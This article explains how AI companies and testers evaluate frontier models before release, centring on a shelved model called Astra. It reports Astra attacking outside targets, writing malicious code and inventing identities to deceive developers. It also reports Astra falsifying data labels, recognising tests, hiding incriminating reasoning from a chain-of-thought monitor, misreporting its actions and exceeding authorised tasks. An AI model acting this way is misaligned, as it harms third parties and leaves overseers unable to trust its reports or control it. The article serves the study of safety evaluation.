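A second test showed that the caution was justified. The UK government's AI Security Institute also gave Astra hacking exercises that Astra had already failed to solve, this time with internet access that seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so nothing real was at risk. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra went beyond the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects and, in some cases, invented identities to deceive their developers.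 When the rules excluded the internet more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. In one group of runs, Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply.

A model's rate can therefore be zero on one test and 12 percent in a fairly similar situation. Anthropic tries to cover more situations with an *automated behavioral audit*. One language model, the investigator, puts the tested model into many scenarios and tries to draw out bad behavior, and another grades the transcripts. The categories in one of Anthropic's system cards include cooperation with misuse, misleading users and being uncooperative without good reason. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic calls the model its most aligned to date on this audit.

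The auditors are themselves language models, so they may have the same problems as automated preference judges. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an independent summary of the method, reports that Anthropic had previously used a version of an older model as the investigator and judge so that no model would grade itself. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used both Mythos Preview and the older Opus 4.6, and the results showed no sign that either favored itself. This is useful evidence against self-preference, but it can't rule out a bias that both models learned at Anthropic. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this objection to the company's evaluators. It argues that some of Anthropic's conclusions are more confident than its methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

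### Models that recognize a test

All these measures work best if the model behaves in a test as it would in use. Testers look for signs of *evaluation awareness*, or recognition that it is being tested, in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. In the Codex simulation, OpenAI found such signs in 9.6 percent of Astra's runs and 2.8 percent of Sol's, compared with 0.76 percent in the original employee traffic. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reassuring, but the check can detect only awareness that the models put into words.

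Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much higher rates of test awareness in its own scenarios. Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51 percent at the highest. In one simulated research task, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100, about 200 times the rate. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that because Astra expressed awareness of being tested so often, its low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

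Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes noticed real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly recognized them as fake, the 60 attacks would be much weaker evidence about its behavior on the real internet. AISI didn't know how much this mattered and was running further experiments. It also noted that models from other companies had attacked real systems after wrongly concluding they were simulated.

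The chain of thought is also becoming a less reliable source of evidence. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. The monitor that flagged 73 of Sol's results and 34 of Astra's relied on the chain of thought, so part of the drop could be because Astra's misbehavior was harder to see. This is a bigger concern for deliberate underperformance, which can look exactly like an honest failure, than for destructive actions, which a monitor can usually recognize from the action itself.

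### What decides a release now

The Astra system card's sections on safety, health, factual errors and alignment give no win rate over a baseline model. OpenAI instead bases its case for the release on the kinds of tests described above, an assessment of how dangerous the model's abilities are, and the safeguards around it. Astra reached the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's risk framework, and that level required safeguards even for use inside the company. Employees could use Astra only after it passed alignment tests, and at first only under restrictions.

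OpenAI uses many of the same tests for smaller releases. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an October update, covers unsafe requests, attacks, health, factual errors, restrictions and deception. Anthropic uses a similar mixture. One of its cards draws on the behavioral audit, reports from early users, automated monitoring of the model's use inside the company, and a review of the model's training data.

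GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest evidence that such tests can stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October 2026, but said on September 28 that it had shelved the model because it didn't meet internal standards for safety and alignment. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, relaying a Reuters account, adds that OpenAI gave no new release date.

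The model had also improved in a way that users would have noticed. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less "lazy", meaning partly that it gave up less often when a task became hard. A model that finishes more tasks and hides its shortcuts could easily win a preference test. Unlike with the GPT-4o update, OpenAI let problems with honesty and authorization outweigh better performance.

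The news reports give no scores or threshold. Jain said only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", so outsiders can't tell how far short it fell or whether OpenAI had set the bar in advance. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) seven weeks later, on November 17.

Mowshowitz raises the same problem with Anthropic in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later system card. He argues that the company gathers a lot of data on each risk but then decides by impression whether the model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, and he tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low. But he wants Anthropic to state which results would have changed its mind on biological risks. That would make the decisions easier to check, especially when a company is under pressure to release a model.

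A separate objection is that the tests are too ordinary to support general claims. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* strongly rejects calling a model better aligned because it received fewer flags on mundane tasks, and applies this criticism to both companies. The objection is strongest against claims about situations unlike those tasks, such as an agent with a real chance to escape oversight. It is weaker against the count itself, because employees did give Codex these tasks. For them, 34 serious flags instead of 73 would be a real improvement, provided the monitor missed no more of Astra's misbehavior than of Sol's.

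Preference tests are still useful for qualities such as tone and clarity, where users' preferences are much of what developers want to know. OpenAI also uses user reactions to find errors. It tests a new model's factual accuracy on difficult ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a mistake, and checks whether the model repeats that mistake or makes another. The score doesn't depend on whether users like the new answers.

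OpenAI also used a head-to-head comparison to check the Codex simulation. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, saw an original piece of work and a simulated one by Astra, and had to say which was real. It chose the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Unlike most preference judgments, these choices had a right answer. But the figure would not have been lower if Astra had recognized the simulation by a clue that Sol overlooked.
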